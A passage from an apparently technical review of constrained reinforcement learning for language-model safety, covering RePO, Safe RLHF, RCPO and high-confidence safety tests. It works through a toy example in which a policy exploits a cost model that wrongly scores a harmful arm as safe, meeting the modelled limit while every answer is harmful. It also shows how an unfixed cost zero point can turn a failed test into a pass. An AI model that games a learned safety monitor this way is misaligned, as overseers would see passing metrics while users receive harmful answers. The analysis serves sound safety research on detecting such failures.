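Peng and colleagues tested the objection on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer. Their method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe answers. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In each batch, safe answers train the model on helpfulness alone, and only unsafe answers incur the penalty.

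RePO answers the objection, but its limit is harder to satisfy. The average of max(C, 0) must be zero, but a language model, like any softmax policy, gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. If any possible answer is harmful, the average stays above zero and the usual dual update never lowers λ. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model with no unsafe answers may be impossible. The method makes sense as a way to reduce harmful answers, but it cannot satisfy the stated constraint.

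*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Because it doesn't train the policy under a constraint, the policy can't get stuck in an infeasible local minimum, but the method still depends on its harm scores.

### Feasible according to the cost model

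Suppose the two-armed problem has a third arm, D, with reward 0.8 and a true cost of 1, and the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of 0. The limit on the expected cost is still 0.3. According to the cost model, the best policy picks A with probability 0.3 and D otherwise:

| | Reward | Cost according to the model | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true cost | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Best policy for the cost model | 0.86 | 0.3 | 1 |

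Both arms that the second policy uses are harmful. Yet the optimal multiplier is only 0.2 and the measured cost equals the limit, so the training curves would look like those of a successful run. A stricter limit does not help, because even with a limit of zero on the modelled cost, the policy always picks D and its true cost is still 1.

RCPO updates λ using the original constraint, so λ rises if a misleading guiding cost leads to a policy that violates that constraint. Safe RLHF uses its cost model for both the penalty and the λ update, so the update can't reveal errors in the cost model.

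On test data, the cost models of Dai and colleagues classified 95.6% of answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. These figures are for answers generated before the next stage of training. That training favours answers with high reward and low modelled cost, which can make misclassified answers more common.

Collecting new labels is the most direct remedy. In each round, Dai and colleagues had people label the current model's answers, then trained a new cost model on those labels. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The final figure of 2.45% comes from human labels, so it does not depend on the cost model being accurate. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset for this kind of training, instead showed that cost fell as measured by a fixed cost model, which is weaker evidence.

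Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. They train the model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then score its answers to held-out prompts. The algorithm returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is at most zero. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

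For example, suppose the held-back answers have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound is −0.04 and the model passes, but with 400 prompts it is 0.05 and the model fails. This test is better than trusting the training average because it accounts for sampling error and allows the algorithm to return no model.

But the test also uses the learned cost. If the cost model scores every answer 0.3 too low, the true average in this example is 0.1, and testing more prompts only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

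The zero point is a further problem. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons and on labels that marked each answer as harmful or harmless, which places zero at the boundary between the two. Chittepu and colleagues use only comparisons, which determine the difference between two costs but not their level. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but lowers the average cost by 5, which could turn a failure into a pass. A limit on the average has no definite meaning until some other step fixes the zero.

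The same risk arises outside chat models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) trains agents to obey rules written in ordinary language and adjusts λ according to a predicted cost. The method needs no true cost in training or evaluation, which helps when nobody can write the cost as a formula, but then only a separate check can reveal a wrong prediction.

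### Missing multiplier curves

Checking whether a run has reached an infeasible local minimum requires the history of λ as well as the cost, but few applied studies publish λ for the runs that matter most. Bohez and colleagues plot λ for Minitaur and the relative weights for the robot arm. Huang and colleagues plot λ for the energy limit at three learning rates, and training ended near 60 J with each. Dai and colleagues plot λ for the first of their three rounds.

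These curves mostly show limits that training met. For the self-collision limit, which every algorithm failed to meet, Huang and colleagues show the cost but not λ, so readers cannot tell whether λ was updating too slowly or training was stuck at a local optimum that violates the limit. Their energy curves are also averages over ten seeds, which could hide a single stuck run.

For language models, even a complete history of λ would not be enough to show that the original constraint is satisfied. In the example with arm D, λ settles at 0.2 while every answer is harmful. Human labels collected at several points during training would reveal the problem, because labelled harm would stay high while the modelled cost met its limit.
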